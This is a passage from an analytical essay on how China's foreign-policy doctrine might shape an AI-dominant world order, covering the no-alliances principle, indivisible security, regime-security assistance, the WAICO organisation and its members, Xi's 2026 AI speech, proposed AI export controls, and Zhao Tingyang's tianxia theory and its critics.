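Xi wants countries to reject "group politics and bloc confrontation", and Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng think Beijing wants a security order without military alliances. By inference, the main effect of such an order for an AI-dominant China would be to discourage weaker countries from pooling their AI resources. Suppose China had 40% of the world's computing power for AI, and the next three countries had 25%, 20% and 15%. Together, the three would have 60%, and by sharing chips, researchers and models, they might build a better system than China's best. If they accepted that such a grouping was illegitimate, China would stay ahead of each of them.

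China would give up little in return, since its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea.

The case against AI blocs is reasonable, because alliances frighten the countries outside them and two blocs racing each other might take risks with AI that neither would take alone. But giving up alliances makes weaker states safer only if something else protects them. China's foreign ministry looks to the UN for that protection, but China can veto Security Council resolutions.

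A rule against alliances would help China most if it had the *most capable systems* but not a decisive strategic advantage, because an alliance among other countries could then determine whether China's lead lasted. If China had only the *widest adoption*, its rivals might have better AI and could resist China without allies. If it had a *decisive strategic advantage*, an alliance would come too late to matter.

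### Whose security would count?

The Chinese foreign ministry's statement of indivisible security makes no exception for China or for AI, so other countries could use the principle to object to a Chinese lead. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trained a system that could break into any country's power grid. India could complain, in Beijing's own words, that China was strengthening its security at India's expense, and ask China to restrict the system or let Indian experts examine it.

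But China could use the same words against India. If India began a crash programme to catch up, Beijing could call it a threat to China's security and demand that India stop. Russia has already made this kind of argument about NATO. It is conjecture that Beijing would do the same over AI, and Xi's 2026 warning against overstretching national security in AI would make that argument awkward.

Which side had the better case would depend on the starting point, which the doctrine doesn't specify. If the starting point is equality, China's lead is already a gain at India's expense. If it is the existing balance, with China ahead, India is the one upsetting it. A dominant China would prefer the existing balance and would be in a strong position to insist on it.

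Cold War Europe found a partial way around this problem. The Helsinki agreement introduced modest measures for observing and inspecting military activities, and a conference in Stockholm in the 1980s made them politically binding and verifiable, as Graef and Kühn describe. Governments could then check what their rivals' armies were doing without first agreeing on whose fears were legitimate. For AI, the equivalent might be advance notice of large training runs and inspectors in data centres. The foreign ministry proposed nothing so specific in 2023. Unless China accepted such rules, the principle of indivisible security would restrain it only as far as it wished.

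### Regime security as a service

Chinese officials already offer to help other governments stay in power. On 9 September 2026 Wang Xiaohong told Vietnam's police minister that China wanted the two countries to protect "political security" together. He also promised Myanmar's interior minister firm support for domestic stability, according to Xinhua (董 and 朱, 2026, *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞*).

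Greitens and colleagues think China has a comparative advantage in protecting governments from threats at home, while the United States is better placed to defend countries against foreign attack. Hungary, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates can therefore take security assistance from both.

All of this is documented, but how AI would change it is inference. The service currently needs a lot of people, because China trains foreign officers a couple of dozen at a time, often over several weeks, and somebody has to act on what the cameras record. A sufficiently capable AI system could watch every camera in a city, read messages in the local language and pick out the likely organisers of a protest. Once China had built such a system, supplying it to a second government would cost far less than training a second police force. As in the Laos example, China would stay within its rule of non-interference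 because the government itself had asked for the help.

A ruler who bought this service would depend on China more than an ordinary customer does. A president can live with a faulty payroll system, but might be overthrown without the system that warns of a coup. If Chinese engineers maintained the warning system, Beijing might also learn of a plot before the president did, and could choose whether to pass on the warning. This is conjecture, but presidents do worry about such risks.

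Governments can limit their dependence. The Central African Republic's presidential guard took training from Russia's Wagner Group as well as from China. In 2022 ten Pacific island countries, led by Fiji and the Federated States of Micronesia, rejected a regional pact proposed by China that included police training. China has since pursued police cooperation with several of them individually, including Solomon Islands, Samoa and Kiribati.

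## What has China built for AI governance, and who has joined?

China has tried to bring the whole world into its plans for governing AI, whereas it arranges police cooperation mostly country by country. In under three years, it has gone from issuing a statement of principles to setting up an international organisation based in Shanghai.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Two years later, China submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). In the initiative, the government asks countries to build a community with a shared future for mankind and repeats the first commitment of the Global Security Initiative word for word, extending its existing doctrine to AI. It also says all countries have an equal right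 to develop and use AI, opposes technology monopolies, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The resolution is not binding, so it passed easily by consensus, and even the United States co-sponsored it.

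A year later the government published a longer programme, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). Beijing proposes thirteen points, including data centres and networks for developing countries, common technical standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and joint laboratories and datasets. It also wants public services to lead in adopting AI, especially healthcare, education and transport. That would spread AI quickly, since one health ministry can choose a system for a whole country. The government calls the UN the "main channel" for closing the digital divide, but it proposed a new organisation of its own on the day it released the plan.

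### What is in the WAICO agreement?

Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its stated aim is to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

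RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO is to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. Xinhua puts training and technical cooperation for developing countries first. It adds that WAICO will match supply with demand, which in practice means bringing together countries that want AI and those that can provide it.

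Chinese officials have been much less open about who will run WAICO. In its July summary, Xinhua says the agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The summary names no governing bodies, gives no voting rule and doesn't mention funding. Xinhua does say that members will respect sovereign equality, but that doesn't settle what the voting rules will be. The members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank are also equal as sovereign states, yet China has just over a quarter of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, so China alone can block them.

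The other WAICO members could outvote China if each member had one vote, and any one of them could block a Chinese proposal if decisions required consensus. But China might not need extra votes to shape decisions if it paid most of the budget and supplied most of the experts, and the official accounts don't rule that out.

WAICO's relation to the UN is also loose. It is not a UN agency, and Xinhua reports only that it will "explore" cooperation with the UN and other organisations. This fits awkwardly with China's 2023 support for an institution within the UN, and with the foreign ministry's later statement that it doesn't want to create a framework outside the existing order. Beijing can answer that many useful organisations exist outside the UN, and that WAICO will help carry out UN agreements on development and digital technology. However, a UN body would have given China's rivals a say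 from the start, whereas WAICO began with the countries that accepted China's invitation.

Joining requires very little of a government. Xinhua says members remain free to work with anyone else and that WAICO will not put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. Indonesia can therefore sign and still buy American models. The same assurance about limits protects China, which has more AI development to limit than any other member. Unless the unpublished details are much stricter than the summary, an AI-dominant China could belong to WAICO, and even host it, without accepting any restraint on its strongest systems.

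Officials are still setting the organisation up. Xi declared in July that it had "come into being", but China's legislature approved the agreement only on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China was the first country to ratify and would push to get WAICO running, according to Xinhua. Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November. The Russian state news site Vesti reported that the government had instructed the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

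### Who signed, and who stayed away?

By November, 38 countries had become founding members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* break down the original group by region. Eight more names come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and from a notice by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Together they account for 37 of the 38:

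| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and four others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

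The July breakdown rules out the United States, Canada, Mexico, Britain, Australia and every member of the European Union as signatories. These reports do not name India, Japan or South Korea among the Asian signatories, and a signature from any of them would almost certainly have made headlines.

WAICO's named members include Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, so it is not a club of autocracies. But China is the only named member with an AI developer close to the frontier, so it would have a very large technical advantage inside the organisation even if it never led the world in AI.

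The Chinese government says the Global Governance Initiative has about four times as many backers as the WAICO agreement has signatories. Countries seem more willing to praise a Chinese initiative in a joint statement than to sign a treaty. China's mediation body and its anti-fraud alliance also began with about as many countries as WAICO did.

Public trust in China on AI looks low, at least in richer countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries by the American pollster Pew Research Center, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. About two thirds of these countries are rich, though. Pew polled in Indonesia and Brazil but not in Pakistan, Kazakhstan or Laos, and it did so before WAICO existed. The question was also only about regulation, and people who distrust China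 as a regulator may still use a Chinese model because it is free.

China has also stayed out of at least one rival effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign either, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so China's absence is poor evidence that it is especially hostile to safety rules.

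### What did Xi promise in July 2026?

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he made four points:

1. Countries should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI to modernise their industries.
2. They should keep AI under human control, with laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.
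3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and "humanity's common values" should shape its values.
4. Countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, recognise the UN's important role, and help developing countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

Xi didn't name the four global initiatives, but his points match their subjects in the order he launched them: development, security, civilisation and governance. The speech is therefore the clearest case so far of the leadership applying its whole doctrine to AI.

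His point on security extends the principle of indivisible security to AI, so other governments could quote him if China restricted its own AI in the name of national security.

He also spoke about AI escaping human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, says this was his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She doubts it proves that he shares many Western researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated control partly as a matter of preserving human judgement.

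Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the new emphasis to China's progress in AI. She writes in the same forum that when Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show that it shares other countries' concerns. If Lu is right, China's rise in AI has already made at least one part of its position more cautious.

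The point about civilisations is harder to put into practice. Under Chinese doctrine, each civilisation decides what common values such as democracy mean, but a developer still has to train a model to answer questions about them. Johanna Costigan, also in the DigiChina forum, points to Taiwan, which is building its own language model from Taiwanese government data, ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this. Beijing would reply that Taiwan is not another country, so Xi's promise to respect the cultures "of different countries" doesn't apply. That reply is consistent, but it means that whether a culture is protected depends on whether Beijing recognises the state behind it.

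### How much is China offering?

Xi added three pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars.
- AI application centres with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
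- Access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI.

China's training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or between seven and eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. The Chinese state says it trained three times as many foreign police officers in the past year.

The six centres could matter more, because they would give China a permanent presence in every developing region. That presence would extend to countries that have not joined WAICO, such as India, which belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. But Xi gave no budgets, locations or opening dates for the centres. MAZU is the easiest pledge to check, because anyone can count the countries that receive it. Its flood warnings are useful to people whatever they think of Chinese foreign policy.

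None of the pledges includes chips or computing power. Yao Xu, the secretary-general of the Fudan centre, writes in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), an article for Xinhua, that a few countries and large companies have an absolute advantage in computing power, data, models and talent. Xi's training places would help with talent, and open Chinese models already improve access to models, but a university in Dar es Salaam, for example, would still have to find the computers to run them.

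### A seat at the table, or a supplier?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke after Xi the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

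China's foreign ministry reported in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that Guterres and the other speakers "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". Guterres went less far in the remarks that Xinhua quotes. He welcomed an organisation that might give more countries a voice, and his warning about a handful of countries would apply just as well to an AI-dominant China.

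Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks WAICO has a more commercial purpose. She sees it as a rival to Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way of getting developing countries to build on Chinese technology. Xinhua's summary partly supports her view. Besides matching supply with demand, WAICO is to promote "AI Plus" programmes in member countries, which share their name with China's own policy for spreading AI through its economy. China is by far the strongest AI developer in the organisation, so it will probably do most of the supplying.

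Yao rejects one-way technology export, arguing that developing countries urgently need the ability to choose, apply and govern AI on their own terms, which ready-made products do not provide. This standard is useful because outsiders could apply it to WAICO's own work. For example, Tanzania would become more independent if WAICO's courses taught its officials to compare suppliers and run open-weight models themselves, but less independent if they taught those officials to operate one Chinese company's software.

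*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, warns that China's efforts are largely self-serving. It argues that they are meant to help China catch up in technology and export norms that ignore human and political rights. It urges democracies to strengthen their own AI governance before China can set the global rules.

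The article quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent because it needs them "at this stage". If Gao is right, China will have less reason to support openness once it leads in AI, although it may still want foreign customers.

Xinhua describes WAICO as a forum that avoids constraining its members, so fears that it will write the world's rules look exaggerated so far. Technical standards are a more plausible route. If 38 governments bought systems built to specifications China had drafted, foreign companies would have to meet those specifications to sell in those countries, even if their own governments had never joined WAICO.

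The Strategist also suggests that WAICO may disappoint Beijing, as the treaty against weapons in space did. China and Russia proposed that treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries backed it. The comparison is weak, because a weapons ban would require military powers to give something up, while WAICO offers training and technology to countries that want both. Schaefer also points to China's poor record in founding technology organisations, but considers WAICO's offer more attractive than most. She said in July that she would not be convinced until a broader range of countries signed. Nine countries have joined since then. None is a major AI power, and none of those whose names are known has a large economy.

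### Is AI a public good if exporting it needs a licence?

In the 2025 action plan, the Chinese government called AI "an international public good". Economists call something a public good if nobody can stop others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else, as with a lighthouse. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

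According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The effect on a government abroad would depend on how it gets its AI:

| How the foreign government gets Chinese AI | Treatment in the draft | Could Beijing cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| It downloads a model whose weights are already public | Exempt | No |
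| It waits for a new open-source release that involves a listed technology | Simplified licensing | Only before the release |
| It uses a model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered | Yes, at any time |
| It has a restricted model installed on its own servers | Licence required | Yes, by refusing the licence or later updates |

Only the downloaded model is close to a public good such as a lighthouse. The draft controls would not restrict remote access, but a provider can end that access overnight. A foreign government would be more independent if it installed a restricted model at home, but it would need Beijing's permission to do so. Chinese officials may not have intended this, but the controls would steer foreign users of the strongest closed models towards remote access, which leaves them most dependent.

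This does not contradict China's action plan or Xi's statement in July. The plan promised the open flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources", and a government can always call a listed technology sensitive. Xi's wording was narrower than the plan's, referring to "international public goods relating to AI", which could mean training courses and weather warnings. But this does contradict the broader claim that AI itself is a public good, because foreigners may install the model only with a licence.

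The controls are harder to reconcile with Xi's complaint about overstretching national security, which he made three months before the draft appeared. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a respectable reason and fits what Xi said about malicious use, but it is also close to the reason Washington gives for its own controls. Arcesati noted in July, when the media were already reporting possible restrictions, that Beijing's motive might be fear of losing technology and know-how.

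Strict export controls would be self-defeating if China's strength were *widest adoption*, because it would gain from having as many users as possible. They would matter far more if China had the *most capable systems*. Officials could then decide which governments got a model that nobody else could supply, and a refusal would be hard to distinguish from a technological blockade. Part of the system for controlling exports already exists. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so the commerce ministry will probably learn who wants them before it decides whom to refuse.

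## What is tianxia, and is it hierarchy under another name?

*Tianxia*, "all under heaven", is an everyday Chinese word for "the world". As a political idea, it starts with the world as a whole, whereas Chinese officials start with sovereign states, which they say should treat one another as equals. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made *tianxia* into a modern theory of world order in a bestselling 2005 book. *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'* (Zhao 2006) gives the word three meanings: the earth, people's hearts and a world institution. The earth and its people already exist, so his theory is mainly about the institution.

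The political idea comes from the Zhou dynasty, which took power in northern China around 1046 BCE. The Zhou came from a small state that overthrew the Shang dynasty, and they had to keep the loyalty of many states that together might have been stronger, a problem Zhao (2008) describes in *Debating China's Future*. Asian Review of Books' *"Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance" by Zhao Tingyang* credits the solution to the Duke of Zhou, the king's chief minister. Local lords governed their own lands and took part in shared rituals, and in return the king had to rule virtuously. The Zhou realm was smaller than modern China, but "all under heaven" in principle included everyone.

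The system decayed through centuries of war between the lords and ended in 221 BCE, when the ruler of Qin united China under central control. According to Zhao, the new emperor wanted to restore tianxia until his minister Li Si pointed out that he would have more real power over a smaller, centralised state. After that, Zhao (2008) writes in *天下体系的一个简要表述*, tianxia lost its institutional meaning and survived mostly as a moral and political symbol.

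The term *tianxia* was briefly revived under Mao. In 1957, according to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, the journalist Chu Anping warned that China had become a *dang tianxia*, a "party empire". The party branded him a rightist, and *tianxia* largely disappeared from public debate until scholars like Zhao took it up again.

### A world with no outside

Zhao explained how he came to the idea at a 2019 debate with other philosophers in Berlin, published as Zhao, Feger, Gosepath and colleagues' *Berlin debates* (2020). He had long believed in Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace, but decided that it could work only among states with similar values, religions and political systems. It therefore had no answer to what the American political scientist Samuel Huntington called the clash of civilisations. Zhao also thinks that deterrence, sanctions and the balance of power have never resolved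 a deep conflict. He proposes three principles instead:

1. *Internalisation of the world.* All nations belong to one shared system, so there is "no outside".
2. *Relational rationality.* Reducing mutual hostility comes before maximising one's own exclusive gains.
3. *Confucian improvement.* One party gains if and only if all others gain.

"No outside" is partly an economic idea. If a power station causes acid rain in a neighboring country, its owners can ignore the damage because foreigners suffer it. Economists call this a negative externality. In a single world system, the damage would count as the system's own loss, and someone would have to take responsibility for it.

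Zhao would leave states in charge of their domestic affairs and add a level above them, with a world constitution, to deal with problems such as nuclear weapons, climate change, financial crises and AI. In a review of Zhao's book *All under Heaven*, the historian Zarrow (2025) explains that "world sovereignty" would limit national sovereignty on questions that affect all humanity.

Zhao illustrates relational rationality with arithmetic. When people pursue only their own interests, the result may be 2 + 0 = 2, where the winner takes everything, or 1 − 1 = 0, where both sides are ruined. When people trust each other and cooperate, the result can be 1 + 1 = 3. His example is Chinese villagers who used to take turns bringing in one another's harvests, without pay and without counting who gained more.

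The German philosopher Walter Pfannkuche replied in Berlin that self-interest can produce this too. If people shut cheats out of future deals, a rational egoist will keep his word. Zhao answered that trust also makes cooperation much easier and rules out the worst outcomes, such as war. This describes well what two roughly equal parties can gain, but it doesn't explain why a party strong enough to take 2 should settle for less.

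Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, argued that if one member of the system could dominate the others for a long time, domination would be its rational choice, especially if it had an ideology to make its rule look legitimate. Zhao agreed with him entirely about the danger. He said that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak, and that humanity is lucky to be in this position. A state with a *decisive strategic advantage* in AI would no longer be weak, so by Zhao's reasoning it would have lost the main reason to behave morally, though he did not draw this conclusion about AI or China.

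### The rewritten golden rule

Zhao has also rewritten the golden rule. In its traditional Confucian form, people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Zhao objects that this lets the "I" decide what is good for everyone. In Hanafi (2024), *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, an interview by the sociologist Sari Hanafi, Zhao proposes instead "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them".

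The difference matters for technology exports. Under the traditional rule, a government that accepts facial recognition on its own streets could supply it to another country. It would first have to find out whether people there objected if it followed Zhao's rule. Beijing's doctrine of non-interference requires only the other government's consent. Zhao's rule is much stricter than that doctrine if "others" includes ordinary Laotians as well as their government.

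Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict, because it would forbid resisting an invader or fining a polluter if they objected. Someone has to decide which objections count, just as someone has to decide which security concerns are "legitimate" under the Global Security Initiative.

### Who has to gain, and how much?

Zhao derives Confucian improvement from a saying of Confucius. He reads it as meaning that one becomes established "if and only if one lets others be established", in the translation printed in the Berggruen Institute's *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us From Global Chaos*. He considers Confucian improvement better than two standards economists use. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains and nobody loses. It meets the looser Kaldor–Hicks standard if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

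An illustration with invented numbers shows what Zhao's standard adds. States A, B and C each start with 10 units of wealth, and then something changes:

| New wealth of A, B, C | Kaldor–Hicks | Pareto | Confucian improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 11, 8 | Passes | Fails, because C loses | Fails |
| 30, 11, 10 | Passes | Passes | Fails, because C gains nothing |
| 30, 11, 10.1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
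| 17, 17, 17 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Zhao's standard is the strictest of the three. A cannot meet it if C gains nothing, but it can if C gains just a tenth of a unit. A then has almost three times as much as C and has taken about 95% of the total gain. Zhao's standard gives no reason to prefer the last row, where the three states share almost the same total equally.

A's gain in power is larger still. B and C began with twice A's wealth between them, so together they could have resisted it. Everyone is now richer, but A has 30 to their combined 21.1, so they may no longer be able to prevent A from dominating them.

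Zhao could try to avoid this by counting power as well as wealth. But power is largely relative, so A cannot gain a bigger share unless B or C has a smaller one. If everyone had to gain relative power at once, no change could pass the test. The result therefore depends on what counts as a gain.

Whether a deal counts as a Confucian improvement also depends on the starting point. Luise Müller, another participant in the Berlin debate, asked Zhao how he would define an advantage and from what baseline he would measure it. Suppose A cuts off supplies that B and C rely on, and their wealth falls from 10 each to 5. A then restores some of the supplies at a price that leaves A richer and the others with 6 each. The deal is a Confucian improvement if measured from 5, but closer to extortion if measured from 10. A country whose AI ran its neighbours' hospitals and banks could make this kind of offer.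 Zhao called the question profound, then replied with an abstract argument that existence always means existing alongside others, which doesn't settle the baseline.

Zhao was clearer about how much each party should gain. Confucian improvement doesn't promise everyone the same level of well-being, and he doesn't think it should. He compared complete equality to the "heat death" of civilisation, in which nothing differs enough for anything to happen. When Pfannkuche objected that even a slave society can make Pareto improvements, Zhao conceded that gains for everyone would not guarantee full justice. He therefore knowingly accepts the inequality in the third row of the table.

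The standard would still constrain an AI-dominant China, because a change fails it if even one country loses. Suppose Chinese AI made almost every country richer but wiped out call-centre jobs in the Philippines, leaving that country poorer overall. China would have to make sure the Philippines came out ahead before it could call the change a Confucian improvement. It might do this quite cheaply, but Beijing has not committed to making each country better off.

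### Who would be in charge?

Müller also asked whether a central power would have to punish states that refused to cooperate. Zhao replied that altruism is too rare to rely on, that political authority can turn into dictatorship, and that selfish crowds are dangerous too. He offered no practical strategy, and said it was fortunate that he was an armchair philosopher and not a politician who had to build a good society.

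He does propose a way of making decisions, which he calls "smart democracy". As he described it to Hanafi, each voter would cast one vote for an option and one against another. If option A got 51% in favour and 31% against, its net score would be 20. Option B, with 41% in favour and 11% against, would win with 30. The system's advantage is that it favours options that few people oppose.

A committee of scientists would then approve or veto the people's choice. In Berlin, Zhao also gave a veto to a second committee, from the humanities. He traced the design to Jizi, an ancient statesman who proposed five votes for great decisions. The king, his ministers and the people each had one vote, and the other two came from two methods of divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, the plan was rejected even if the king, ministers and people all supported it. Zhao would replace the divinations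 with experts.

Hanafi asked who would nominate them. Zhao admitted that nomination "is always a problem" and suggested going by reputation, for instance by choosing leading scientists who have won major prizes. He would also cut their secret financial links. This method could give China an advantage. If China had the most capable AI systems, it would probably also have many of the most respected AI scientists, and those scientists could end up with a veto over the world's decisions about AI without anyone breaking Zhao's rules.

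Gosepath worried about a similar hierarchy in Confucian thought, where the father knows what is best for the family and the ruler knows what is best for the people. Zhao called this a serious problem and said one of his aims was to remove hierarchy and a hegemonic centre from the old idea. But he also distinguishes what people want from what they need, and compares this to a teacher who has good knowledge that pupils may not want to learn. His version removes the ranking of states but places experts above voters.

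In Zhao and Debray's *Tianxia*, an exchange from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the French philosopher Régis Debray asked what language the world government's constitution would be in, who would appoint its supreme court and where its capital would be. He suspected that a *Pax Sinica* would replace the *Pax Americana*. Zhao replied that tianxia would have no king because "the system itself is king". He likened it to Switzerland, where language groups live together under a weak rotating president whom some citizens can't name. But no Swiss canton is strong enough to overrule all the others, and Zhao did not answer Debray's practical questions.

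The theory also omits companies. Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at Dortmund, told Zhao that corporations make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities and asked where they would fit. Zhao admitted with some embarrassment that he had not studied them. This is a large gap in applying his ideas to AI, which companies develop and sell.

### Is the history imagined?

The Chinese historian Ge Zhaoguang thinks Zhao's version of ancient China never existed. *夢回「天下」，抑或「走出中世紀」？* (Li Xin, 2021), a review of a Taiwanese collection of essays on the subject, sets out Ge's argument. He argues that tianxia in ancient texts usually had an inside and an outside, with civilised Chinese at the centre and barbarians around them, and that the two were not equals. Confucians mostly used the term to mean that everyone should honour a single ruler. Ge adds that China grew from a small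 region into a vast country mainly by conquest, not by winning foreigners over with its virtue.

June Teufel Dreyer, an American political scientist, makes a related case about later dynasties in *Tianxia* (The Nation, Thailand, 2014). China's neighbours often sent tribute and accepted the rank of vassal only when it suited them. In the fifteenth century the ruler of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, refused to prostrate himself to honour the Ming emperor. Korean kings paid tribute to the Qing dynasty while looking down on it, and kept using the previous dynasty's calendar. Rank followed power, as it does elsewhere, and in 1138 the Chinese emperor himself became a vassal of the Jin, whom the Chinese considered barbarians.

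Zhao replies that critics have the wrong period in mind, because the tianxia system ended in 221 BCE, long before the tribute system of the Ming and Qing. He told the Berlin philosophers that the concept of tianxia comes from the Zhou but the theory is his own, so it doesn't much matter what Zhou history was really like, and checking the facts is a job for historians.

That is a reasonable defence of a philosophical proposal, since a good idea can have a mythical origin. But it rules out using history as evidence that the idea works, which Zhao does repeatedly. When Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, objected that the Zhou had really ruled for only 275 years, Zhao replied that their political model had lasted for 800, because powerful lords kept trying to become the new masters of tianxia instead of inventing another system. But if lords fought for centuries to become its master,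 the system was clearly hierarchical.

Zhao is also inconsistent about dates. In his exchange with Debray, he describes an open and diverse ancient China that lasted until 1368, more than 1,500 years after he says the tianxia system ended. Zarrow complains that Zhao "wants to have it both ways". Zhao holds that barbarians were never really outsiders because they too lived under heaven, and Zarrow answers that Koreans and Vietnamese worked hard to stay outside.

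### A new hegemony?

William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, concludes in *Chinese visions of world order* (2008) that tianxia is a new hegemony rather than a post-hegemonic order, and that it updates the hierarchy of imperial China. Nordin argues in *Hegemony in Chinese?* that Chinese visions of world order more generally repeat the hierarchical thinking they criticise in the West. Dreyer, quoted by Zarrow, defines the tianxia system as a "Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals". She can't picture Xi or his likely successors as the benevolent ruler the system would need, and asks who would hold those in power to account.

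Zhao denies that he wants any of this. He says a new tianxia could not mean spreading Chinese values across the world, and would have to adopt good values wherever they came from. In his view it would belong to everyone, and someone from Liechtenstein or Brazil might just as well have proposed it. Zarrow, who is critical of the theory, accepts that Zhao himself is not providing cover for Chinese expansion, although some other writers on tianxia are.

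The charge is unfair as a description of Zhao's aims but much stronger as a prediction. Zhao proposes no rule to stop the richest state from drafting the constitution, choosing the experts or setting the baseline. In the earlier illustration, A would probably do all three. Other states might consent, because they would all have gained something. Western scholars would then call A a hegemon, while Chinese officials could deny that this was *baquan*.

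Ralph Weber, a political theorist at the University of Basel, noticed another weakness during the Berlin debate. Zhao moves between tianxia as something that existed and tianxia as something that ought to exist. This lets him appeal to the ideal when critics attack the history, and point to the Zhou when they call the ideal unrealistic. Weber also thinks the book implies that today's China should become the new core. Zhao replied that the distinction between "is" and "ought" doesn't hold for human institutions, because people create them by choosing among possibilities. That may be true, but people can't learn from the Zhou experiment if it never took place.

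Henry Hopwood-Phillips, a political consultant based in Singapore, is the harshest of these critics. His *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong* (2025) calls Zhao's latest work on tianxia empty and the theory itself a defence of Chinese exceptionalism. In the book under review, Zhao describes ancient China as a whirlpool that drew in its neighbours through the appeal of its writing and culture. Hopwood-Phillips compares this to describing Rome as a purely defensive power, and points to Tibet's long resistance to assimilation. He thinks the theory's real purpose is to let China become global without being absorbed into a Western order.

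Zhao's theory can fairly be called empty on institutions, and Zarrow agrees that Zhao says almost nothing about how to achieve tianxia or what kind of economy it would have. But Confucian improvement does exclude a good deal. China's 2026 restrictions on mineral exports to Japan would fail the test if they left Japan worse off, as would American chip controls if they left China worse off. A Japanese diplomat could therefore quote Zhao against Beijing.

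### Can tianxia do without a centre?

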